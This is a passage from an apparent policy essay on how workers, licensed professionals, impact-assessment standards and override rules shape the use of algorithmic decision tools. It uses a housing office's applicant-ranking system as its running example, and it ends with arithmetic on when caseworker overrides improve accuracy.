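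Researchers in these projects contrasted two perspectives on technology. From the system perspective, technology is a structure that people have to fit into, while from the tool perspective it is something a skilled worker controls. In the housing office, software that fixes the order in which a caseworker opens files follows the system perspective. Software that lets her search the same files for children, medical needs or a recent eviction, and sort them as she thinks best, follows the tool perspective. Both products could use the same model, so a ballot on whether to buy "the AI" would not distinguish between them.

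Designers and workers also have to learn from each other, which takes time and has to start before the main choices are made. Elmqvist and colleagues note that most participatory AI projects begin too late for this. They accept that no local group can realistically help train a model that costs a billion dollars, and see more scope for participation in the systems that organisations build on top of such models. A housing office's staff could influence what the tool shows and when, though probably not what the underlying language model learned.

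Some American union agreements protect professionals' judgement directly. The California Nurses Association has negotiated clauses under which new technology may not limit nurses in using their clinical judgement or speaking up for patients. If software rates a patient as stable and the nurse disagrees, she can act on her own assessment, and the union can file a grievance if the hospital punishes her for it. Under the agreement that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike, studios could not require writers to use AI, so each writer could decide whether to use it.

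An individual nurse cannot sensibly have a right to refuse a hospital-wide alarm system, because her colleagues depend on it. A right to depart from its output when her own judgement differs is more useful to her. But a clause protecting that right doesn't give her the time to exercise it, so unions have good reason to bargain over staffing in the same agreement.

### Decisions reserved for a licensed professional

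A legislature can specify who must decide individual cases, which takes that choice away from both employers and staff. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, does this for health insurance. Insurers review whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, and many use software to do so. Under the Act, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical question may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software that assists in the review must not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

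Other states followed in 2025. Texas prohibited firms that review claims from using automated systems to make adverse decisions, wholly or partly, but still allows them to use such systems for administrative work and fraud detection. Arizona passed a law, in force since July 2026, requiring an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Illinois applied the idea to treatment. Therapists there may use AI for support, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it produces.

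These laws are stronger than co-determination in one respect, because an insurer cannot negotiate its way out of them. They are also narrower, because the insurer still chooses the software, sets its thresholds and employs the doctor who signs the denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this. If the report is right, licensed professionals formally made all those decisions but exercised almost no judgement. Arizona's requirement of individual review addresses this problem more directly than a rule about who signs, but it sets no minimum review time.

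The method also requires the profession to be licensed. A state can check whether a physician has a licence and withdraw it for misconduct. Many housing caseworkers have no licence, so a law that allowed only "a qualified person" to issue rejections would leave their employer to decide who was qualified.

### Whether these rights change systems or only delay them

Employers complain mostly about delay, and there is some evidence that works councils hold technology back. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, combined a 2016 survey of German establishments with data on their employees. Establishments with a works council had less digital technology overall, but where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils were associated with more of it.

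The second result suggests that works councils do not simply obstruct technology. They seem to favour technology that relieves their members of heavy work and to be more cautious about the rest. However, the study predates current AI, and it measured how much technology firms had rather than how good it was, so a lower figure could mean that a council delayed a useful system or that it kept out a bad one.

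Case studies give better evidence of changes in how firms use a system. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) describes how worker representatives in Germany and Norway won limits on managers' use of algorithmic management software. Both countries have strong unions and strong legal rights, so the cases show what is possible under good conditions but not how often it happens. The German union federation DGB is campaigning for more co-determination, but acknowledges in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that reliable studies of AI's effects on workers and firms are rare.

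Early participation may also save time later. Elmqvist and colleagues, citing a 1975 account by Nygaard and a colleague, say that Scandinavian workers resisted change less because they had influence over it. This is plausible, but Nygaard had helped create the approach he was describing. Most complaints about delay cover only the months that negotiations add before a launch. A fair comparison would also count the months an employer loses afterwards when staff ignore or work around an unwanted tool.

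### Whose interests professionals defend

Workers' representatives answer to workers, so a works council may accept a ranking that is unfair to applicants in return for shorter hours, or oppose an accurate one because it threatens jobs. Licensed professions have a financial interest too. The California Medical Association sponsored the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which reserves work for people like its members. The Amsterdam caseworkers, whose judgement Smart Check was meant to improve, had biases of their own.

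Professionals reply that their interests often match their clients'. A nurse who wants fewer patients per shift, for example, also wants time to notice when one of them is getting worse. This is often true of time and staffing, but much less reliably so when clients want to check the professional's own conduct.

The design of a right can reduce the conflict. California's law lets only clinicians deny treatment but does not stop software from approving it, so a patient whose request is plainly justified need not wait for a doctor. Requiring a doctor for approvals too would protect more medical jobs but make patients wait longer. A law that requires a professional only for decisions against a client is therefore easier to defend as protection for the client.

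Override records are a harder case. The charity's caseworkers have good reason to keep them from managers, who might punish anyone who departs from the ranking too often. Applicants have equally good reason to want them examined, since the records would be the first evidence that a caseworker regularly moves families with foreign names down the list. A works agreement could allow regular checks of the overrides for bias without the caseworkers' names, and let an independent reviewer see a name only after a complaint or a clear pattern. The works council and the managers could agree on this without the applicants, but they would have little reason to think of it unless an applicant took part in the discussions.

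## Standards and assessments that require participation

A housing office is more likely to ask applicants about its ranking tool if a procedure it already follows includes that step. ISO/IEC 42005 is an international standard on impact assessments, which examine and document how a system may affect people. IEEE 7000, from the engineering association IEEE, covers system design. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, and Canada's federal agencies have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019. All four allow for consultation, but they differ in how firmly they call for it.

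| Procedure | Who takes part | When, and on what | What the organisation records | Can the result stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Interested parties that the organisation thinks can contribute | At stages it chooses, on benefits and harms to people and society | An assessment, which it shares where appropriate | Only under the organisation's own approval rules |
| IEEE 7000 | Stakeholders that the organisation selects | During early design, on the values at stake and their ranking | A register that links values to design requirements | Only if managers decide to stop |
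| AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody has to, though the preamble suggests affected groups and experts | Before first use, on risks to fundamental rights | A completed template for the authority | No, the deployer needs no approval |
| Canada's assessment | Groups that the agency picks from lists of stakeholders | During design and before launch, on risks and safeguards | Answers and a score, which the agency publishes | Not by itself, but the riskiest systems need approval from ministers |

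### Consultation in impact assessments

ISO/IEC 42005 came out in May 2025 and applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the software company and the housing office could follow it. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe that it affects them, which clearly includes a rejected applicant. But the draft only recommends that somebody in the organisation liaise with the parties who can contribute to the assessment. Its examples are labour representatives and staff in research, marketing, security, operations and legal work. Applicants would have to be included as "other relevant interested parties".

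The law firm CMS presents the standard as more participatory. Its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* states that a good assessment includes consultation with users, vulnerable groups and others whom the system affects directly or indirectly. CMS also writes that organisations "must" take many of the steps in the standard, whereas the draft uses "should". An office could therefore describe its applicants in detail without speaking to any of them and still follow most of the guidance.

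There is a reasonable case for this looseness, because the standard covers organisations of every size and every kind of AI, and a public consultation about a spam filter would waste time. Organisations can set their own thresholds for sensitive uses, decide who signs off and choose when to bring in an outside reviewer. They should also consider a new assessment when the system's data, users or purpose change. If an office added a run of similar complaints to these triggers, applicants would have a way to reopen the question, but the standard does not suggest this.

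Article 27 of the Artificial Intelligence Act is binding but covers fewer organisations. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. It would cover a housing office but not an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants. The duty was postponed and now starts in December 2027.

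Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups this is likely to affect and what specific harm they may suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The article doesn't oblige the deployer to consult anyone. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but a recital only explains a law and doesn't create duties.

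*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Others have tried to fill the gap with guidance. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires, and was written before the EU's AI Office had produced the template required by the Act. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes a handbook meant to keep the assessment from becoming a formality. A public body can adopt either approach, but applicants cannot require it to do so.

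Data protection law goes slightly further. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that must assess the privacy risks of processing personal data to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". Article 27 of the AI Act lets deployers reuse parts of such an assessment, so applicants' views could inform the deployer's own assessment. But the deployer can also rely, in similar cases, on an assessment by the provider. If the software company has never spoken to anyone in the city, the office may rely on an analysis that misses local problems.

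Once the assessment is complete, the office sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, but does not have to wait for a reply. Suppose the office finds that the tool often misplaces families who have just lost their home, and names a complaints form as its response. This would meet the article's requirement to describe the risk and a measure, although a family sleeping in a car may need help before anyone reads the form.

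### Points for consultation in Canada

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place a system at one of four impact levels, and the rules are stricter at each higher level. According to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), the national police force and agencies responsible for employment, transport and veterans have used the tool.

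The questionnaire lists internal and external stakeholders and has the agency mark which ones it consults. Consultation counts as mitigation, and an agency that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its risk score cut by 15%. Level 2 begins just above 25% of the possible risk points, so this cut would move a system at 28% down to level 1. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts have to review a system only from level 2 upwards, so the system would no longer need their review.

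The points give agencies a reason to consult people early. They also give a busy project manager a reason to count a one-hour video call as consultation, because the score depends on whom the agency consulted, not on what they said. In the worst case, a meeting that changed nothing could help a system avoid an expert review that might have found its faults. The agency would still need points from other questions, since most of those on mitigation concern matters such as data quality, privacy and procedural fairness.

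A project with a high score can still go ahead, but under the rules in force in 2024, a system at the highest level needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires agencies to publish the final results and update the assessment both on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

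People the government consulted about the directive supported adding more groups to the questionnaire's lists. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that many also wanted a standardised process for involving Indigenous groups, sexual minorities and others whom automated decisions may affect. They found the government's approach too inconsistent. Their request addressed the questionnaire's weakness, since an agency can mark a longer list of groups as easily as a shorter one.

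### From a worry to a test

IEEE 7000 has the most detailed method for turning what people say into a design. IEEE approved it in 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists its four main processes: exploring the context of use, identifying and ranking values, writing requirements for those values, and designing to address risks to them. A separate process covers transparency.

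*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the method. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group that developed the standard. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders consider which values the system would help or harm if many people used it, how it would affect users' character in the long run, and which values the team considers important enough to preserve in society. The paper uses privacy in a voice assistant as one example of how the translation works.

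A user says she does not want the company to sell records of what she has said. Other people object to unauthorised recording or worry about data security. The team groups these remarks under the core value of privacy. Specialists then add other aspects of privacy from the law and the philosophical literature, because people rarely think of every aspect of a value. This can protect the user against risks she had not considered. However, her remark, which was close to a prohibition, is now one of many entries under a broad heading.

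One of those entries is informed consent, which the team turns into an "ethical value requirement". Users must be able to consent easily, using instantly accessible information that laypeople can understand. An engineer can work with this, but it allows the company to sell the records if the user agrees, whereas she had asked it not to sell them at all. To meet her request, the team would have to write a second requirement banning the sale, and managers who expect income from the data may well resist it.

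The team next looks for threats to the requirement, such as a notice full of legal terms, and chooses controls against them, such as a shorter text. It can also set a threshold for testing, for example that nine out of ten test users must answer three questions about the notice correctly. Test users read the notice because the company has asked them to, but a customer who wants to hear a song will probably tap "agree" without reading it. The product could therefore pass the test even if hardly any customers know what they have accepted.

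The translation is still necessary, because nobody can build or test "I don't want them selling what I say" without first deciding what it implies. The method also numbers each step and records it in a Value Register, so a reviewer can trace a test back to the value behind it. An easy safeguard would be to enter the user's own sentence at the start of the chain and ask her at the end whether the test covers what she meant.

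More formal methods can reveal conflicts that a conversation would miss. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) turn values into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that software can check for contradictions, and demonstrate this on a network of medical body sensors. If one rule required such sensors to alert a nurse at once and another barred them from sharing data without the patient's consent, software could find the conflict before anyone built the system, but people would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

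### Who ranks the values

A project often produces ten or more core values, too many for the team to address at once. Under IEEE 7000, executives and stakeholder representatives rank them by importance to the organisation. The criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities. Those ranking the values also consider existing laws and ethical guidelines.

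Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a fashion shop that wanted to track the location of elderly customers. Students who had read a standard list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue. Other students, who hadn't read the list, visited the shop and talked to customers. They concluded that helpfulness mattered most, because customers would share their location to get quick service. The groups differed both in what they had read and in whom they had met, so either could explain their different conclusions. But the comparison suggests that a team can miss something important if it starts from a list.

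Spiekermann and Winkler also note that the law may move privacy back above helpfulness in the ranking. This is a sensible limit on participation. The customers who spoke to the students could reasonably trade away some of their own privacy, but not the privacy of a customer who never met the students and does not want the shop to follow her.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022) leaves the choice of participants to the organisation. Its abstract refers to communication with "selected stakeholders". Spiekermann and Winkler write that an organisation must be ready to include a wide group of stakeholders and to allow enough time. The standard's introduction presents these only as policies that make the standard easier to apply. Using the standard is also voluntary.

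The evidence for the method comes mostly from its developers. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and Spiekermann and Winkler report that using the method turned up ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. Management students using it identified 54 possible harms and 63 benefits for a telemedicine company in Vienna. These counts show that people think of more when asked systematically, but they don't measure whether the finished product treats anyone better. In a telemedicine case, managers were less willing to change course once they had fixed the business purpose.

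### What companies do with the guidance

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the hopes for stakeholder participation in published guidance with commercial practice. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International, excluding guidance from companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

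Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power, and the same number expected it to improve developers' understanding of the setting where people use a system. Among practitioners, the most common motive was to understand stakeholders' needs, which 58% selected, while 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people it affects.

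| Group | Respondents who said the system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Kallina and colleagues found no significant sign that developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. For the public, the test had little chance of detecting a difference, because only about five respondents had involved the public at all. The percentages are better evidence, because even if all five worked on systems that affect the public, at most one in seven developers of such systems had involved it.

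The timing also limited what participants could change. Companies mostly involved outsiders in testing prototypes or usability, after deciding what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with users or affected people. Eight saw a possible conflict between their employer's commercial interests and what participation might reveal. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

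The survey respondents are not a representative sample of the industry. Ninety-nine came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research and could not filter directly for AI practitioners. The interviewees volunteered, and most saw themselves as defending outsiders' interests, so less sympathetic developers may consult even fewer people. The study covers those who build systems, and a public agency might behave differently. Still, the study gives good reason to expect that a company free to choose its stakeholders will pick mainly those whose approval affects sales.

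Only 28% of respondents involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this among their most important reasons. A clear legal duty to consult affected people would therefore probably change practice more than more guidance would, though a company that consults only to comply may do the minimum.

### Asking whether to build at all

The Situate AI Guidebook (2024) provides questions for a structured discussion of whether, and under what conditions, a public agency should go ahead with a proposed AI system. It is meant for use before the agency commits to the system. Anna Kawakami and colleagues designed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four public agencies and three advocacy groups in the United States.

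The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and models, and the agency's ability to govern it. At the housing office, a discussion of goals might reveal that the backlog comes from missing documents, so a better form would help more than a ranking. In the discussion of data, a caseworker might point out that old files record who received help rather than who needed it most. A tool trained on these files would repeat past decisions, including bad ones.

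Frontline workers can raise such points easily at this stage, before the office has signed a contract or a manager has promised savings. However, using the guidebook is voluntary, and a director who has already chosen a product can hold the discussion and buy it anyway. Kawakami and colleagues designed the guidebook with its future users, which is evidence that it addresses problems they recognise, but this does not show that agencies using it abandon more bad proposals.

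### Consulted or heard

An auditor can establish that the housing office consulted applicants by checking invitations, attendance lists and dates. But the office has heard the applicants only if it also understood their objections and was willing to act on them. The outcome does not show whether it did, because an office that changes the tool may have already planned to do so, and one that keeps the tool may have considered an objection carefully and had a good reason to reject it.

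A duty to respond to each objection in writing would give the auditor more to examine. Suppose the tool moves people down the queue if they have applied several times before, and applicants object that repeated applications may show that earlier help failed. If the office answers that the tool would miss more urgent cases without this factor, an auditor can ask for a test of the tool with and without it. A reply such as "We have noted this concern" gives the auditor nothing to assess. The Value Register in IEEE 7000 is a useful model because it lets organisations look back at why they did or did not make a decision.

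Officials can also invent reasons after a decision, which would be harder if the office had to complete and date its answers before signing the contract. The office should also record the objection in the applicants' own words, since a summary can turn "don't count this against us" into "applicants asked for more information about the factors".

Publication lets the people who took part look for such changes. They know what they said, while an auditor would need a recording. Canada's agencies publish the results of their assessments. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, people consulted about the directive wanted these results to be easier to find and of better quality, and called for a public register of systems. In the EU, the full results go to an authority. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but the summary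 may be too short to include the objections or the answers.

Some details must stay private, such as the circumstances of an applicant whom neighbours could identify. A company may also object to publishing how its model works. But the office can usually explain why it kept a factor without revealing the model or anyone's file, so neither concern justifies withholding the whole exchange.

Outside reviewers can test claims that applicants cannot check. However, Canada's peer reviewers are experts, and a statistician may confirm that a factor improves accuracy without asking whether using it is fair. A reviewer of the consultation itself would need to contact some participants and compare their accounts with the office's record. It would also help if someone other than the project's manager chose the reviewer, since the manager has an interest in a quick approval.

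If an office can adopt only one of these remedies at first, written reasons are probably the best choice, because without them there is little to publish or review. They would not let applicants stop the tool, but they would take a small office far less staff time than a citizens' jury.

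## Standard procedures and professional judgement: when to depart from the rule

A housing office that has answered every objection to its ranking tool in writing still has to decide what caseworkers may do when a ranking looks wrong. Overrides could help a family locked out by its landlord, but they also make the queue less consistent. A sensible policy must account for why professionals depart from procedures and how often they are right when they do.

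### Why front-line staff keep their discretion

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) described teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

Managers find this discretion hard to remove because the work depends on judgement. Some situations are too complicated for a set of instructions, and no manual could cover every hostile encounter a police officer might face. Other tasks require workers to respond to the individual, as when a judge considers an offender's circumstances or a teacher notices what a particular child could achieve. Lipsky added that discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them.

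Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion, because when there are too many to apply, workers choose among them. The welfare regulations of Lipsky's time were so extensive and changed so often that staff could consistently follow only the most basic ones. Similarly, police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law.

Staff also depart from procedures for reasons that have little to do with the case. They have too many clients and too little time, so they invent shortcuts. At best these treat people reasonably fairly, but at worst, Lipsky found, workers give in to favouritism and stereotypes. Prison guards wrote damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean no more than a dirty look. A caseworker might move a file up the queue because the applicant needs dialysis, or because the file is short and she is behind on her daily target. The override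 log would look the same in both cases unless she had to give a reason.

Timmermans and Epstein argue that standards depend on the judgement they seem to replace. No rule can describe all the work needed to apply it, so users have to interpret it, repair it and sometimes work around it. Loose standards may therefore work better than rigid ones, up to a point. The Unix operating system was an obvious candidate for a common standard in the 1980s, but so many designers made their own versions that it lost its promise of compatibility. Similarly, caseworkers can deal with the changed locks if they are required to consider where a family is sleeping now, but applicants have almost no idea what to expect if the rule is to consider anything relevant.

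### How discretion moves to the designers

Computers can take much of this discretion away from front-line staff. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how this happened in the Dutch student grant system. Officials once decided each case personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

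The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But to automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Under a new law in 1986, staff mainly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students increasingly entered the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. A housing office where caseworkers see a ranking on their screens is near the screen-level stage.

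The discretion had moved to the system's designers, who decided how to define vague terms and how to turn the law into decision trees. In the student grant system, the designers translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court did not accept. A mistake in the software could affect every student it covered, whereas an official who misread a rule would have affected only their own cases.

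Automation also removed prejudices like the one about sewing. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it supported only part of the decision, because officials then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three arrangements, which weakens the case for treating a person at the screen as a safeguard. But the software applied legal rules that had a correct answer. Estimates of urgency have no such answer, so fully automating them would not necessarily bring the same improvement.

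Full automation also makes the law more rigid. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if a driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. After 1990, when cameras and computers took over most of the work, the law no longer allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis propose publishing the decision trees, setting up panels of clients to help refine the system, and adding hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm leaves out. A hardship clause restores some individual judgement, though mainly for people who know they can ask for it.

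*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in the federal AI register that the Canadian government released in November 2025. About 86% are for government employees. According to the entries, trained staff generally still make the decisions, but many systems turn what experienced staff know into fixed workflows, criteria and thresholds. For example, border officers once relied largely on experience to judge which travellers needed a closer look, and software now expresses such judgements as features and scores. A tool at Global Affairs Canada converts the knowledge of experienced evaluators into machine-readable markers for aid projects, which makes their assessments easier to repeat on a large scale. It also provides explanations that help people check the results.

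Many of these systems influence a case before anyone decides it. One highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications related to hiring foreign workers. The officers can read the rest of the file, but they are more likely to miss details the designers did not consider essential. Other systems flag cases for attention. An officer can dismiss a false alarm, but cannot correct the system's failure to flag a case if nobody opens the file. Das and colleagues therefore argue that judgement has moved from the decision itself to the earlier choice of what deserves attention.

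The study by Das and colleagues is good evidence of how agencies describe these systems, but weaker evidence of how staff use them. The researchers did not observe any staff, and 44% of the systems were still in development. The register rarely covers how employees learn to interpret the output. For one border system that produces security flags, it does not specify whether officers must act on a flag. If they may ignore it, they could have more discretion than the description suggests.

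### The case for following the rule

Designers can reply that fixed criteria often work better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and Recht (2025) reviews the evidence since then in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Meehl compared experts with statistical rules on questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. He assumed that both had the same information.

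An early example came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each man one or zero on each factor and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared a cut-off of ten favourable factors with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists.

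| Forecaster | Correct when forecasting no violation | Correct when forecasting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| At least ten favourable factors | 86% | 51% |

The rule narrowly beat the better psychiatrist on one measure and tied on the other, but neither psychiatrist matched the rule on both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule had to classify everyone.

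Later reviews found the same pattern across many fields. Recht cites a meta-analysis of 136 predictions by William Grove and colleagues (2000). Mechanical rules were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and experts were clearly better in less than 6%. The rest showed little difference. In a review of 48 predictions by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%. An expert who departs from a rule expecting to do better therefore needs a good reason.

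The rules can be simple. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarises research in which weighted sums of numerical facts predicted numerical results, such as graduate students' grades, better than clinical intuition did. The "improper" models are sums whose weights nobody has optimised, like Burgess's ones and zeros.

Recht thinks that rules win almost by definition once people agree to judge forecasts by their average success. Suppose a forecaster makes a prediction *p* for each of *N* people and receives a score *S*(*p*, *y*) when the outcome *y* turns out to be 1 or 0. People with the same recorded data *x* form a group and receive the same prediction. If a group has *n*ₓ members and the outcome is 1 for a share *q*ₓ of them, the average score is

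*S*avg = Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) [*q*ₓ*S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ)*S*(*p*ₓ, 0)].

The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on *q*ₓ and the scoring method. A statistical rule uses an estimate of *q*ₓ from past cases.

Suppose that 100 housing applicants have given identical answers on the form, and 30 of them will lose their homes within a month. A rule that predicts none of them will lose their homes is right in 70 cases. A caseworker who picks out 30 people on a hunch will, on average, find nine of those at risk and correctly leave out 49 of the others, so she is right in only 58 cases. To do better than the rule, she needs to know something that is not on the form.

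The example also shows why the choice of score matters. A forecast that nobody will lose their home is the most accurate one available, but it is useless to an office that wants to prevent homelessness. If the office gives more weight to missed emergencies, the best rule changes. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score largely determines which procedure is best.

Meehl accepted that an expert may know a decisive fact that the rule does not contain. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict he will stay at home. The changed locks are the same kind of fact. But Meehl insisted on counting how often experts are right when they say a case is different. If they do worse than the rule in those cases, the office should follow the rule despite their objections.

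This test is fair, although a housing office would find it harder to apply than a parole board. The board can find out whether someone it released was convicted again. If the office moves a family up the queue and the family keeps its home, nobody can be sure whether the help worked or the case was never urgent. The office would need other evidence, such as the judgement of a panel that reviews past files without seeing either the tool's ranking or the caseworker's decision.

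Recht also warns that rules become outdated as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have lost their value. Staff who are out of practice at judging cases themselves may not notice when this happens. Recht adds that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average. That is a good reason to let applicants explain unusual circumstances. It is not a reason to prefer a less accurate caseworker in ordinary cases, because each applicant is more likely to get a correct decision from the method that makes fewer mistakes.

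### When an override helps

For yes-or-no decisions, a little arithmetic shows how good overrides have to be. Suppose the tool marks each application as urgent or not urgent, and caseworkers reverse a share *r* of its recommendations. Let *w* be the share of those reversed recommendations that were wrong. Reversing the wrong ones adds *rw* to accuracy, and reversing the correct ones subtracts *r*(1 − *w*). The total change is

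*rw* − *r*(1 − *w*) = *r*(2*w* − 1).

Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and caseworkers override it 100 times. Those overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them, at least 51, are in cases the tool got wrong.

| Overrides that hit an error | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 30 of 100 | 30 | 70 | 76% |
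| 20 of 100 | 20 | 80 | 74% |

The last row shows what caseworkers would achieve on average by choosing files at random, since the tool is wrong in a fifth of all cases. Caseworkers in the middle row are clearly better than chance at finding the tool's mistakes, but they make the results worse. A caseworker in that row can honestly remember many occasions when she was right and the tool was wrong.

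A more accurate tool leaves less room for useful overrides. If it is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, it makes only 50 errors. Staff who override it 100 times cannot raise accuracy, even if they correct all 50 errors, because the other 50 overrides would replace right answers with wrong ones. A manager who expects conscientious staff to override one recommendation in ten would then be asking them to introduce errors.

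Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true. Let *A* be the harm of leaving an error in place and *B* the harm of replacing a correct recommendation. Overriding prevents an average harm of *wA* and causes an average harm of (1 − *w*)*B*, so it pays when

*w* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

Suppose it is nine times as harmful to leave an urgent family waiting as to treat a less urgent one as urgent. When the tool has marked a family as not urgent, *A* is 9 and *B* is 1, so a caseworker should move the family up if there is more than a 10% chance that the tool is wrong. In the middle row of the table, if all 100 overrides moved such families up, they would prevent 270 units of harm and cause 70, so they would be worthwhile even though accuracy fell to 76%.

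When the tool has marked a family as urgent, the caseworker should move the family down only if she is more than 90% sure that the tool is wrong. The office could therefore let caseworkers move families up on their own authority but require a second opinion before they move anyone down. If the tool's designers have already allowed for the difference in harm, it will mark more doubtful cases as urgent, and fewer of its "not urgent" recommendations will be wrong. Fewer cases will then meet the caseworker's threshold for moving a family up, which stays at 10%.

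Like the acceptable error rate, the figure of nine is a value judgement. In a queue, *B* must also include the harm to the families who move down when another family moves up. These families are absent when the caseworker decides, which is a good reason to ask applicants about the weights in advance.

With more than two options, a caseworker can correctly reject a recommendation and still choose the wrong alternative. Suppose a tool sorts applications into five levels of urgency, caseworkers override it 100 times, and the tool was wrong in 60 of those cases. If caseworkers choose the right level in only half of the 60, they correct 30 cases and introduce errors in the 40 where the tool was right. Accuracy falls even though most of the overrides rejected a wrong recommendation.

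Field studies of people overriding AI can help show what values of *w* staff reach in practice, but an office also needs to collect its own figures, which would take a while. If a panel finds that 60 of 100 overrides were of actual errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. A result based on a single caseworker's ten overrides would mean very little.

The office could learn more by recording why caseworkers override the ranking. It could then use Meehl's test to compare cases in which the caseworker named a fact missing from the form with those in which she only felt that the ranking was too low. If the first kind of override does well and the second badly, the office can keep the first and discourage the second. If caseworkers keep naming the same fact, the office should probably add it to the form.

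### How medicine treats departures

Clinical guidelines are the most developed precedent for a standard that professionals are sometimes expected to depart from. A guideline recommends what to do for a type of patient, and the clinician decides whether that advice suits the individual patient.

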